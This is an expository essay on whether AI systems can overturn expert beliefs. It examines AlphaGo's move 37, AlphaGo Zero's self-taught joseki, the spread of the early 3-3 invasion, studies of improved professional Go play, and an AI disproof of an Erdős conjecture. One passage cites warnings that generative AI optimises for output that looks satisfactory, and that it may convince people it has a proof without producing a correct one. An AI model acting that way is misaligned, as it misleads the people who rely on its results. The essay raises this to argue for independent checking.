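# Can AI Systems Overturn Human Beliefs? From AlphaGo's Move 37 to Disproved Conjectures

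## What it means for a machine to overturn a belief

A machine can outperform people at a task without correcting them, which requires showing that something they believed or practised as a rule was wrong. In 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. DeepMind, the company that built the program, says in *AlphaGo* that its 37th move in the second game upset centuries of received wisdom. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose AI models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) observed in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. A Go player's rule of thumb and a mathematician's conjecture are different kinds of belief, and different evidence counts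 against each.

### Three kinds of belief

Many expert beliefs are conventions, rules of good practice that experts teach and follow without proof. Go players learn which opening moves are bad, and they memorise joseki, the standard sequences of play in a corner of the board. Each rule implies that players who break it will tend to do worse. One game is weak evidence against a rule, because a player can win despite a bad move. A machine contradicts the convention if the discouraged move does at least as well as the usual one over many games, or if calculation shows that it does not worsen the player's result.

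A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed and many may believe, but nobody has proved. Its terms are exact, as are the conditions for disproving it. If the statement covers all cases, a counterexample makes it false, whether that is a single case or a family of them. This is true however much evidence supported the conjecture, and whether the counterexample came from a professor or from a program with a long record of mistakes.

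People also hold beliefs about what a body of evidence can show. Radiologists learn which signs of disease appear on an X-ray, and they develop a sense, often unspoken, of what an X-ray cannot reveal. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues noted that medical images contain no known sign of a patient's race that would be obvious to a human expert. They then trained neural networks (programs that adjust a large set of numerical weights to fit examples) on chest X-rays, mammograms and other scans, and the networks still predicted race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives similar examples of networks that predict smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina.

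A belief of this last sort is that nobody can infer a particular fact from a particular kind of image. A machine contradicts it by predicting that fact well from images it wasn't trained on. Even then, it may be unclear which feature of the image carries the information, and a network can rely on something incidental. Gichoya and colleagues therefore tested whether anatomical and other bodily differences between populations could predict race by themselves.

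Any of these beliefs may be a consensus, meaning that most informed people in the field hold it at a given time. Many conventions and conjectures are never that widely held. Some Go players dispute a joseki that others teach, and mathematicians propose conjectures that their colleagues have no opinion about.

### Four tests

A machine has overturned a belief when four things are true:

1. People held the belief, or acted on it.
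2. The machine's result contradicts it.
3. People can check the result without trusting the machine.
4. Informed people changed their minds.

A machine can overturn a belief only if people already held it. Before the work of Gichoya and colleagues, nobody knew that a network could recognise race from a chest X-ray, but that doesn't mean radiologists had considered the question and decided it couldn't. The best evidence of a prior belief is a record from before the machine's result, such as a textbook that warns against a Go move or a long run of professional games in which nobody played it. Without such a record, it is easy to invent a consensus afterwards, because a surprising result looks more impressive if everyone had believed the opposite.

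Most impressive results don't contradict anything people believed. A result can be new without refuting a belief. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, mentions that language models easily write a Shakespearean sonnet about a specific episode of a television show, which arguably no person can do. The sonnet may be the first of its kind, but it doesn't show that any existing belief is false. Superhuman performance doesn't imply that a belief has been overturned either. Cunningham dates machines' lead in arithmetic to Pascal's calculator of 1642, but a working calculator gives the same sums that a careful clerk would have reached more slowly.

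A program can even set a record by agreeing with human experts more often than any program before it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's developers trained a network to predict which move a human expert would choose in a given position. The network was right 57.0 per cent of the time, well above the 44.4 per cent achieved by the best earlier system from another group.

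An independent check matters more when a claim comes from an AI system than when it comes from a human expert. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, not for the property that the output is supposed to indicate. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician writing with Alon and colleagues, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Neither a fluent argument nor the system's earlier successes can therefore replace a check.

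The kind of check depends on the belief. In mathematics, experts can read the proof, or they can turn it into a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Tao says that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) goes further and describes trust in mathematics as migrating from the referee to the Lean compiler. Readers still have to trust a computer program, but it is a separate program that only checks proofs, and they don't need to trust the system that found the proof.

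Games allow a weaker check. The rules determine who won, and players can try the disputed move themselves or give the position to a different engine (a program that plays or analyses games). But two engines trained in the same way may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In medicine, the comparable check is to test the prediction on new patients, preferably at another hospital.

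A correct proof can refute a conjecture without changing anyone's belief in it, if nobody has read the proof. Tao reports that websites such as the Erdős problems database, which collects the questions Erdős posed, already hold dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. He thinks many of them are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number, no human expert has volunteered to verify and vouch for them. He sees acceptance by the mathematical community as a slow, human process that authors and their tools cannot complete on their own. People can also change their minds too readily. Players may drop an old move only because a strong engine rates it poorly, without checking whether the move is actually bad.

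### Where a system's knowledge comes from

It is not obvious how a system that learned everything it knows from people could contradict them. AlphaGo began as such a system. Its first stage was imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what people did or wrote. Silver and colleagues used a policy network, a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. They took 30 million positions from an online Go server and adjusted the network to give more probability to the move the human player had made. This stage did not favour winning moves over losing ones.

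Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data may limit a system's performance. They introduced AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, and compared two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other only on games against itself. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

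Cunningham argues that an imitator can still surpass the people it imitates, in five ways. It can average out the random errors in their answers. It can answer questions in each subject as the specialists who write about it would, which no single person can do across all subjects. It can combine several people's knowledge to answer a question that lies between their fields. It may start from different assumptions about how to fill gaps in the data, and so find a pattern that people missed, such as a cycle in a long series of astronomical observations. And it can pick up tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but cannot put into words.

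Some of these routes are more useful than others for overturning a belief. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everybody shares. A model that draws on specialists reproduces their consensus, so it will be wrong where the people who write most about a subject are wrong. Cunningham found, for example, that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, would readily list the character traits of people born under Virgo. To beat the best human answer on every question, a system would have to combine knowledge, start from better assumptions or exploit tacit knowledge. Cunningham, writing in 2023 and 2024, knew of no clear-cut example of a language model doing so by starting from better assumptions.

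He also identifies tasks where human opinion is the truth by definition. A sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so a machine whose interpretation differed from everyone's would be wrong and could not overturn their belief.

AlphaGo's second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for outcomes, such as a won game or a correct answer. The policy network played against earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The trained network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version that had only imitated people. Silver and colleagues then used these self-play games to train a value network, which estimates how likely a player is to win from a given position.

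AlphaGo combined the two types of network with tree search, a method of looking ahead through possible continuations. The policy network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves at each step. The value network, together with fast simulated games, judged the positions the search reached, so the program did not have to follow every line to the end. After each line, AlphaGo updated its estimates of the moves that had led there, and when time was up it played the move it had explored most often. The policy network's habits, learned from people, guided the search, but the chosen move could still differ from the one that network had rated most likely. The designers used the imitation-trained policy network because it worked better as a guide than the stronger self-play version. They presumed this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

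AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started from random play, generated 4.9 million games in about three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. During training it arrived at several joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals already used, and later it came to prefer variations they had not known. Its independent discovery of a human joseki is evidence for that convention, and its later preference for something else is evidence against it. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the method as no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. That seems right as far as human opinion goes, but the system still depends on its own games and learns little about positions that never arise in them.

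A program that calculates exhaustively needs no training. It works out every possible continuation, uses the rules to determine the result of each finished game, and reasons backwards to find the best move for each side. Human opinion plays no part, and the answer is as certain as a proof, provided the program contains no error. Silver and colleagues estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. The number of possible sequences then has more than 120 digits for chess and about 360 for Go. Because of these numbers, complete calculation is feasible only for smaller games or for positions near the end of a large one.

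Outside games and mathematics, a system can learn from what happened to people instead of what experts said about them. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, describes a network that learned from X-rays of arthritic knees. Radiologists had already graded the severity of the disease in these images, and a network trained only on their grades would have learned to grade as they did. The researchers trained theirs mainly to predict the pain score that patients gave for each knee. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and kept another 1,295 people aside for validation. A pain score is still a human judgement, but the patient is judging their own knee, not the X-ray. The network is therefore limited by the information in the image and the quality of the pain scores, rather than by what radiologists think an X-ray can show. If patients report their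 pain inconsistently, the network has less to learn from.

Language models can also learn from outcomes when a program can test their answers. A checkable reward is a training signal that comes from such a test rather than from a person's opinion of the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that for many tasks, it is hard to demonstrate the right path to an answer but easy to tell whether the answer is right. The model attempts a problem in its own way, a program tests the answer, perhaps by running the code the model wrote, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

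*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with the older practice of training on people's ratings. Training on ratings can already take a model beyond imitation, since people can recognise a better answer than any they would have written. Cunningham cites a model trained on human evaluations whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. But if the raters share a false belief, they will give low marks to an answer that contradicts it. A checkable reward removes the raters, but it captures only a narrow notion of quality, and where correct answers are rare the model may make many attempts before it earns any reward to learn from.

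Whether a model can overturn a belief also depends partly on how its answers are checked. Some checkers compare the model's answer with a key that people wrote, so the model gets no credit for a correct answer that contradicts the key writer's opinion. A checker that verifies each step of a formal proof doesn't use a key, so it will accept a valid disproof of a statement that every mathematician believes.

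## AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol

On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo broke a rule of thumb about how much room to give an opponent along the side of the board. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. The stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Under the match rules, White also received 7.5 points as compensation for moving second.

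Players number the lines from the nearest edge. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, because the edge already forms one wall. Players traditionally use the third line to secure territory and the fourth to build influence, meaning strength towards the centre that helps in later fights.

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that players traditionally use it to press the opponent's stones down and reduce their influence. It is usually played against a stone on the third line, which gives the opponent a strip of territory two points deep and the attacker a wall facing the centre. Against a stone on the fourth line, the attacker has to play on the fifth, and the strip becomes three points deep, which is conventionally considered too much to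 give away.

### Game 2

DeepMind staged five games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in Seoul. Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, relayed the moves between the program and a physical board, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). Lee had studied AlphaGo's October 2015 games against Fan Hui, the European champion. He said he was unsure only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Go Magic, but he lost the first game.

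AlphaGo played Black in the second game. About an hour in, it played move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line against a white stone on the fourth, in a largely open area on the right side of the board. One of the two English-language commentators called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, who had become an adviser to DeepMind after losing to AlphaGo, also found it odd. After about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already played, and he said he had never seen a person play it. One member of a Go players' forum passed on a second-hand report, in the thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, that the Chinese professional Gu Li and others had laughed at the move.

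In some popular accounts, Lee left the room because the move had shaken him, while in others he was already out when AlphaGo played it. A commentator guessed during the broadcast that Lee had gone to wash his face and recover. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply, which is better evidence of how much the move troubled him.

The game lasted almost five hours. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo's estimates had favoured it from about the midway point, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. Lee resigned by putting a captured stone back on the board, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Google A.I. Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016). Lee Sedol told reporters afterwards that he was "speechless" and had never felt he was leading (Youkyung Lee, *Human Go champion 'speechless' after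 2nd loss to machine*, 2016).

It is less clear how much move 37 contributed to the win. Hassabis later called it the critical move of the game. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game, called it rare and intriguing, but he also thought Lee's answer was exquisite and believed control changed hands several times before the endgame. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a blog post from the same day, connects move 37 to two earlier unusual moves. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top of the board when professionals would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15, it played a peep, a threat to cut two stones apart, much earlier than players usually do. In Kierulf's reading, a later move at the bottom and the shoulder hit at move 37 made the plan work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory at the bottom. If he is right, move 37 was good because AlphaGo had stones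 on the board that a conventional player would not have had.

The convention also had exceptions before 2016. In the forum thread, Robert Jasiek recalled that the professional Takemiya had played reducing moves as high as the sixth line, conceding territory on the fourth, when he was building a large centre. Jasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of AlphaGo's move. So trading fourth-line territory for the centre was not new, but people were surprised that a player would do it in this position.

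### How the search reached an unlikely move

AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games, yet the program played a move that hardly any human would make. Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper describes the version that beat Fan Hui. That version's policy network was trained on 160,000 games from the KGS server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, and over a third of them were handicap games.

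Self-play then trained AlphaGo to win, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. This reward doesn't penalize a move that gives up a few points if the chance of winning stays the same. That may explain some of AlphaGo's unconventional moves, since players often judge a move by the territory it gains. Later in game 2, commentators thought AlphaGo's move 167 was a plain blunder because it seemed to give Lee a chance. An suggested that such a slack-looking move might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

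Self-play also helped keep the value network from memorising games, as it had when the team trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could do well by recognising the game instead of evaluating the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated over 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

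They built each of these games in three stages. The imitation-trained network played the opening, the program then made one legal move at random, and the stronger self-play network finished the game for both sides. They kept only the position right after the random move. The value network therefore learned how games turned out after moves that neither policy network was likely to choose.

Each simulation in the tree search starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree. At every step it takes the move with the highest total of

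Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that have tried this move. The constant c sets how widely the search explores and was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

When a simulation reaches the end of the explored tree, AlphaGo estimates the position's value with the value network and also has a simpler policy play the game out to the end. The simpler policy chooses each move in 2 microseconds, while the full policy network takes 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo averages the two results and updates Q for every move along the path.

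The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. At first it mostly helps moves that people would be likely to play. But the bonus for an untried move keeps growing with N for any P above zero, however small. The table shows an example with c = 5 and N = 100,000. The values of Q are invented, and the untried move starts at Q = 0, which stands for an even game.

| Move | P | Visits (n) | Q | Bonus | Total |
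|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.3 | 60,000 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.108 |
| Unlikely move, untried | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Unlikely move after one good evaluation | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.079 | 0.199 |
| Unlikely move after one bad evaluation | 0.0001 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.079 | −0.121 |

The untried move has a bonus of about 0.16, equivalent to 8 percentage points of winning probability, which is enough to put it ahead of the favourite. After the search tries the move once, the bonus halves. If the evaluation is good, the next simulation tries the move again; otherwise, the search does not try it again until N reaches roughly 1.5 million.

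At the end of its search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Once an unlikely move has 50,000 visits, its bonus is only a few millionths, so only a good evaluation can keep the search returning to it. A low P therefore delays a move without ruling it out. AlphaGo was fast enough to make up for the delay, because it could play out about 1,000 games a second on each processor thread, and the single-machine version had 48 processors.

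Silver and colleagues also measured how much the rest of the program added to the policy network. They used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games. The policy network scored 1,517 when it chose moves without search, and the complete program on a single machine scored 2,890.

The program that played Lee in Seoul was a later version than the published one. In their AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call it similar in most regards, with larger networks and longer training. Its value network was trained on fast games that the full program, including search, played against itself, and the team repeated this process several times. Its judgement of positions was therefore further from human play than the published version's. The example above shows how the rule works, but it doesn't reconstruct the calculation behind move 37.

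### What "one in ten thousand" measures

Accounts of move 37 often give its probability as one in ten thousand. On a Google Arts & Culture exhibition page, Fan Hui explains that this was AlphaGo's calculation of the chance that a player would select the move. Only the policy network trained on human games estimates such a chance. The value network doesn't give probabilities for moves, and self-play had trained the other policy network to win games, not to predict human moves. The network trained on human games also supplied the prior probabilities, P, in the published search.

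The figure is therefore an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move. It doesn't measure how likely AlphaGo was to play it, or how good the move was. Nobody counted how often professionals played it in similar positions. The network had learned from games on an internet server, which the AlphaGo Zero paper describes as amateur games, so its estimate applies most directly to strong amateurs. Fan Hui says that no experienced human player would ever have played the move. The network's estimate supports "very rarely" better than "never", and even "very rarely" is hard to check when the estimated probability is this low. Silver and colleagues report that the move the network rated most likely matched the human move 57 per cent of the time, but this reveals little about the accuracy of its estimates for moves it rated very unlikely.

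The one-in-ten-thousand figure may also not be the P that the search used. AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities with a softmax temperature of 0.67 before using them in the search. In the usual definition, a temperature below 1 makes likely moves more likely and unlikely moves less likely. The example in the table treats 0.0001 as the value after rescaling. If it was the network's raw output instead, the bonus would have been much smaller, and the search would have needed far more simulations to reach the move because of the bonus.

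### What later engines made of moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo's victory in game 2 is only weak evidence that the shoulder hit was sound. Another engine's analysis is a better test. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later and much stronger program that anyone can use, would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

That supports the move, with a small criticism of its timing. Like AlphaGo, KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with tree search, so the two programs could make the same mistake, and later engines do have serious blind spots. But KataGo is not a copy of AlphaGo, and it did not play in the game, which had finished three years earlier. Professionals were also ready to learn from the move. Google DeepMind (2017) quotes the world champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that no move was impossible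 to play any more.

The same kind of check gave a different verdict on Lee's move 78 in game 4, the best-known human move of the match. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that Lee lost game 3 after using all of his main time and two overtime periods, while AlphaGo had more than eight minutes left. In game 4, on 13 March, AlphaGo built a large sphere of influence at the top of the board and led by roughly ten points. Lee then played move 78 inside an area that had looked sealed, and according to Go Magic, it linked several weaknesses in AlphaGo's position that had seemed irrelevant. AlphaGo failed to find the right answer, made a series of poor moves and eventually resigned. Lee's only win denied the program a clean sweep, as Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported.

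Go Magic adds that, according to stronger modern engines, the move should not have worked, because Black was still comfortably ahead with correct replies. Both moves astonished spectators and preceded a win, but engine analysis supports only move 37.

AlphaGo may have missed move 78 because of its search rule. The rule applies the same formula to the opponent's replies as to AlphaGo's own moves, so the search also neglects replies that people rarely play. This gets worse deeper in the tree, where fewer simulations pass through each position. If only 1,000 simulations reach a position, an untried reply with P = 0.0001 has a bonus of about 0.016, a tenth of the bonus in the earlier example. AlphaGo may therefore not examine a strong but unusual reply a few moves ahead until the opponent plays it. This explanation is an inference from the published rule, and the cause could also be that the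 value network gave the wrong values to the positions that followed.

Lee couldn't repeat his game 4 win in the last game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. In his commentary on the last game, in Google DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, Fan Hui says that Lee drew on the experience of game 4, took territory in the corners and played his opening unusually fast, as if he had prepared it.

### AlphaGo Zero

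The program that played move 37 still began its search with moves that humans tended to play. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, removed this human influence. After 36 hours of training, it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the same time limits as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 of Google's specialised processors, while its opponent used 48.

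Silver and colleagues then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for about 40 days on 29 million self-play games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but it had started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of human data than the 100–0 result does, though the hand-designed features also differed.

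AlphaGo Zero has a single network that gives both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. In each self-play position, a search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search visited most, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The team tested each new network in 400 games against the current best, and used it to guide the next round of self-play searches only if it won more than 55 per cent of them.

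In Seoul, the original AlphaGo's imitation-trained network stayed fixed during play, so it would have given move 37 the same low probability if the position had come up again. In AlphaGo Zero's training loop, a move that does well in the search becomes more probable in the next network, so later searches reach it sooner. The team also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight, so that the search could try moves the network had rated as unlikely.

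Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero discovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that human professionals use. Silver and colleagues recorded when five of these first appeared in its games and how often each occurred afterwards. They also tracked the most frequent corner sequence at each stage of training. After 10 hours it was a weak move. After 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from both edges. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later dropped it for a variation they had not known.

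These counts show what the program chose, but not how much worse the abandoned sequences were. In self-play, a tiny difference in the estimated chance of winning can make one sequence replace another almost completely. Human players might never notice the difference. To conclude that a joseki is bad, someone would have to compare the positions it leads to, with good play on both sides.

The program also learned in a different order from people. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. But it learned ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, late in its training, while human players learn to read them in their first lessons.

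AlphaGo Zero outplayed a network trained to imitate games on the KGS server. In professional games, the imitation-trained network rated the professional's move most likely 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network. A larger, stronger self-taught network reached 51.3 per cent after 40 days of training, so greater strength didn't always move the networks further from human choices.

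The results for predicting who won the professional games are less clear. In the paper's figures, the self-taught network has the smaller error, 0.177 against 0.207, but a sentence in the accepted manuscript says the imitator predicted winners better. The team gave game results little weight when training the imitator, to stop it from memorising them, and this may have made its predictions less accurate.

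Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who was not an author on the AlphaGo Zero paper, as concluding that reinforcement learning can do much better than reliance on human expertise. The comparison supports his conclusion for Go, but the network trained to imitate human play had learned from amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how well the same network would have played after learning only from the best professionals. AlphaGo Zero also had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate the result of any sequence of moves and score every finished game without human help.

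## How Go and chess players changed their play

Move 37 depended on the stones around it, so professionals could admire it without changing how they usually played. AlphaGo's early invasion at the 3-3 point had a wider effect, because players can use it in nearly every game. AlphaGo introduced it in online games around New Year 2017. By May, the world's top-ranked player was using it in almost every official game.

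### The 3-3 invasion

Go players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from each edge. The stone is well placed to expand along both sides, but an opponent can still invade the corner at the 3-3 point, diagonally below it. The invader usually survives and takes the corner territory, while the defender builds a wall around the outside that gives influence over the sides and the centre.

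In conventional theory, this was a bad trade in the opening, when the board is still empty and a wall is most useful. Lin (2017) wrote in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that players would once have ridiculed an invasion under a lone 4-4 stone, and that only beginners had tried it before AlphaGo. Players considered invading only when the usual approach from the side was poor, for instance because the defender already had stones on both sides. Xu Ying, a professional, told the magazine The World of Chinese that teachers never allowed children to play the 3-3 point so early. Both accounts date from after AlphaGo's games, but they agree with each other.

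AlphaGo played its 60 online games under the name Master. The World of Chinese reports that it regularly invaded at the 3-3 point in these games, but the professional Michael Redmond counted only two early invasions, which he still found shocking. In the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), he adds that AlphaGo invaded early about 40 times in a later set of 50 games against itself. That version invaded whenever there was no urgent fighting elsewhere.

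In the textbook version of the invasion, the invader finishes with two moves that make the corner safe, and the defender's two replies strengthen the wall. AlphaGo left out both exchanges, as Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo*. This leaves the corner slightly less secure, but the invader can either finish the sequence later or escape along the side, and the opponent can't prevent both. The wall also gives the defender only moderate influence. Lin calls the two exchanges a blind spot because everyone who had learned the sequence played them automatically.

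Lin says players still regarded the wall from the full textbook sequence as far better than the corner. Players who followed the old convention had therefore judged the final position correctly, but they were wrong to assume that the invasion had to lead to it.

Human players soon developed the idea further. Li Zhe, a Chinese professional, argued that the real purpose of the invasion was to take away the 4-4 stone's base, the space near the edge where a group can make itself safe. An ordinary approach from the side leaves the corner to the defender, but an invasion leaves the defender with a wall that has no base and that the invader can attack. In April 2017 Li invaded at move 7 and then placed a stone that limited the wall's usefulness. Lin thought that by move 25 it was hard to tell which side was attacking.

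Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, took up the move and won a string of games with it, invading as early as move 6. On 23 May he tried it at move 7 against AlphaGo, to see how the program would handle its own strategy, and lost by half a point. An American Go Association column describes him invading at move 3 as Black, the earliest Black can invade.

Ke Jie's winning streak is weak evidence that the move is good, because he was already the strongest human player. Self-taught programs are better evidence. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned the invasion, as did Leela Zero, a publicly available program trained in a similar way. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* shows that the invasion was extremely rare in the first third of Leela Zero's versions and then suddenly became popular. The 12 most frequent patterns in the training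 games were all related to the invasion.

These counts are good evidence against the rule that an early invasion is a mistake, but they don't establish that invading early is better than an ordinary approach. Some players in 2017 went further and claimed that the usual approach had been the mistake. Lin thought it was too early to say, and treated the invasion as one more option.

*The 3-3 Invasion 1* (resigning in sente, 2021) calls the 3-3 invasion probably the most prominent change in Go strategy since AlphaGo, studied and played by both professionals and amateurs. By then, forms of the invasion had become the most common corner sequences in professional games.

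Players gave up other conventions less completely. According to a Go saying, there is only defeat on the second line. Baker and Fan show a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line for only four points of territory. The stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo won by wearing down White's influence. AlphaGo also played its own version of the "Magic Sword", a famously complicated corner sequence, giving up access to the outside for territory. Most players would have rejected this version because it gives the opponent a powerful wall, but the Korean professional Kim Jiseok tried it in a tournament and won.

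### Did professionals' moves improve?

Popularity is a poor measure of a move's quality, because professionals follow fashions too. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional moves had improved. The researchers analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, where they thought players learned most from AI.

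For each move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position, and the team compared the chances of winning after the two moves. Their decision quality index is

100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in per cent. A player who finds KataGo's move scores 100. If KataGo's move would give a 50 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 47, the score is 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 patterns of play for each decision, or 58 billion in total.

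The index changed little in the 66 years before 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017.

The team also measured novelty by comparing each game with all earlier games in the database and finding the first move that made the sequence new. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scored 50. Scores tended to fall over the decades, since a growing record makes it harder to leave known sequences early, but they rose sharply after 2016.

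Here, a sequence of moves is "novel" if nobody had played it before, even if each move is ordinary on its own. Kierulf (2017), in *Moves to Unique Game*, checked almost 90,000 professional games and found that a typical game became unique at move 11 or 12. Ke Jie's first game against AlphaGo, which included his 3-3 invasion, was unique by move 5, as are only about 4 per cent of games.

In a regression that adjusts for the player and the move number, the quality of novel moves rose by 1.11 points after superhuman programs arrived, while that of other moves rose by 0.60. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than the others, and the gap shrank to 0.09. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contributed more to decision quality than known ones. By these estimates, that is true of the improvement, but novel moves were still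 very slightly worse.

An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move is large for the opening, where a single move rarely lowers a player's chance of winning by much. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the improvement adds up to about 18 percentage points of winning probability by KataGo's estimate. It didn't necessarily change who won, because both players had improved.

### Understanding or memory

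The study cannot compare professionals who learned from AI with similar professionals who didn't, since AlphaGo's games were available to all of them. The jump could therefore include the effects of anything else that changed in 2016 and 2017, although the long flat stretch before it makes a coincidence less likely. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) helps a little by separating the months after AlphaGo beat Lee from the period that began in October 2017, when open-source programs came out. Players could at first study only the games AlphaGo had played, but the open-source programs let them analyze any position.

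Players might have learned the reasons behind the engines' moves or memorized the moves. Either would raise the average quality of their play after 2016, so the average alone doesn't show which they did.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorisation explained the improvement. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Move quality also rose at moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would have ended.

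To check whether players were copying their new moves from engines, the team generated 600,000 moves from games between engines and added them to the record as if they predated 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed, even though human copies of those sequences no longer counted as new.

These results are evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players repeat whole openings move by move. They are weaker evidence against memorised corner sequences, because a position can be new as a whole while one corner is familiar. For example, a player who knows the modern 3-3 sequence by heart can use it at move 30 in a game unlike any other. A player might also remember KataGo's second choice, or the first choice of a different engine, and the test would count that as a departure from AI. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation, and they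 leave open whether the novelty caused the better moves.

The measure of quality is also limited because its win rates come from KataGo, and professionals train with KataGo or similar programs. If these programs make the same error in evaluating a move, a player who adopts that move will score higher without playing better.

It is less clear whether play has become more uniform. *PGD* (2022), a dataset of professional games, shows that agreement between professionals and AI in the first 50 moves rose sharply after 2016. Players who follow the same engine should come to play alike, and the popularity of a few 3-3 sequences is consistent with this. But agreement with an engine is only an indirect measure of uniformity, because engines often rate several opening moves almost equally. The rise in novelty suggests that play has become more varied, at least in the order in which players combine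 their moves. Novelty and uniformity could both have increased if players quickly left the old openings and then settled on a smaller set of new corner sequences.

### AlphaZero's chess

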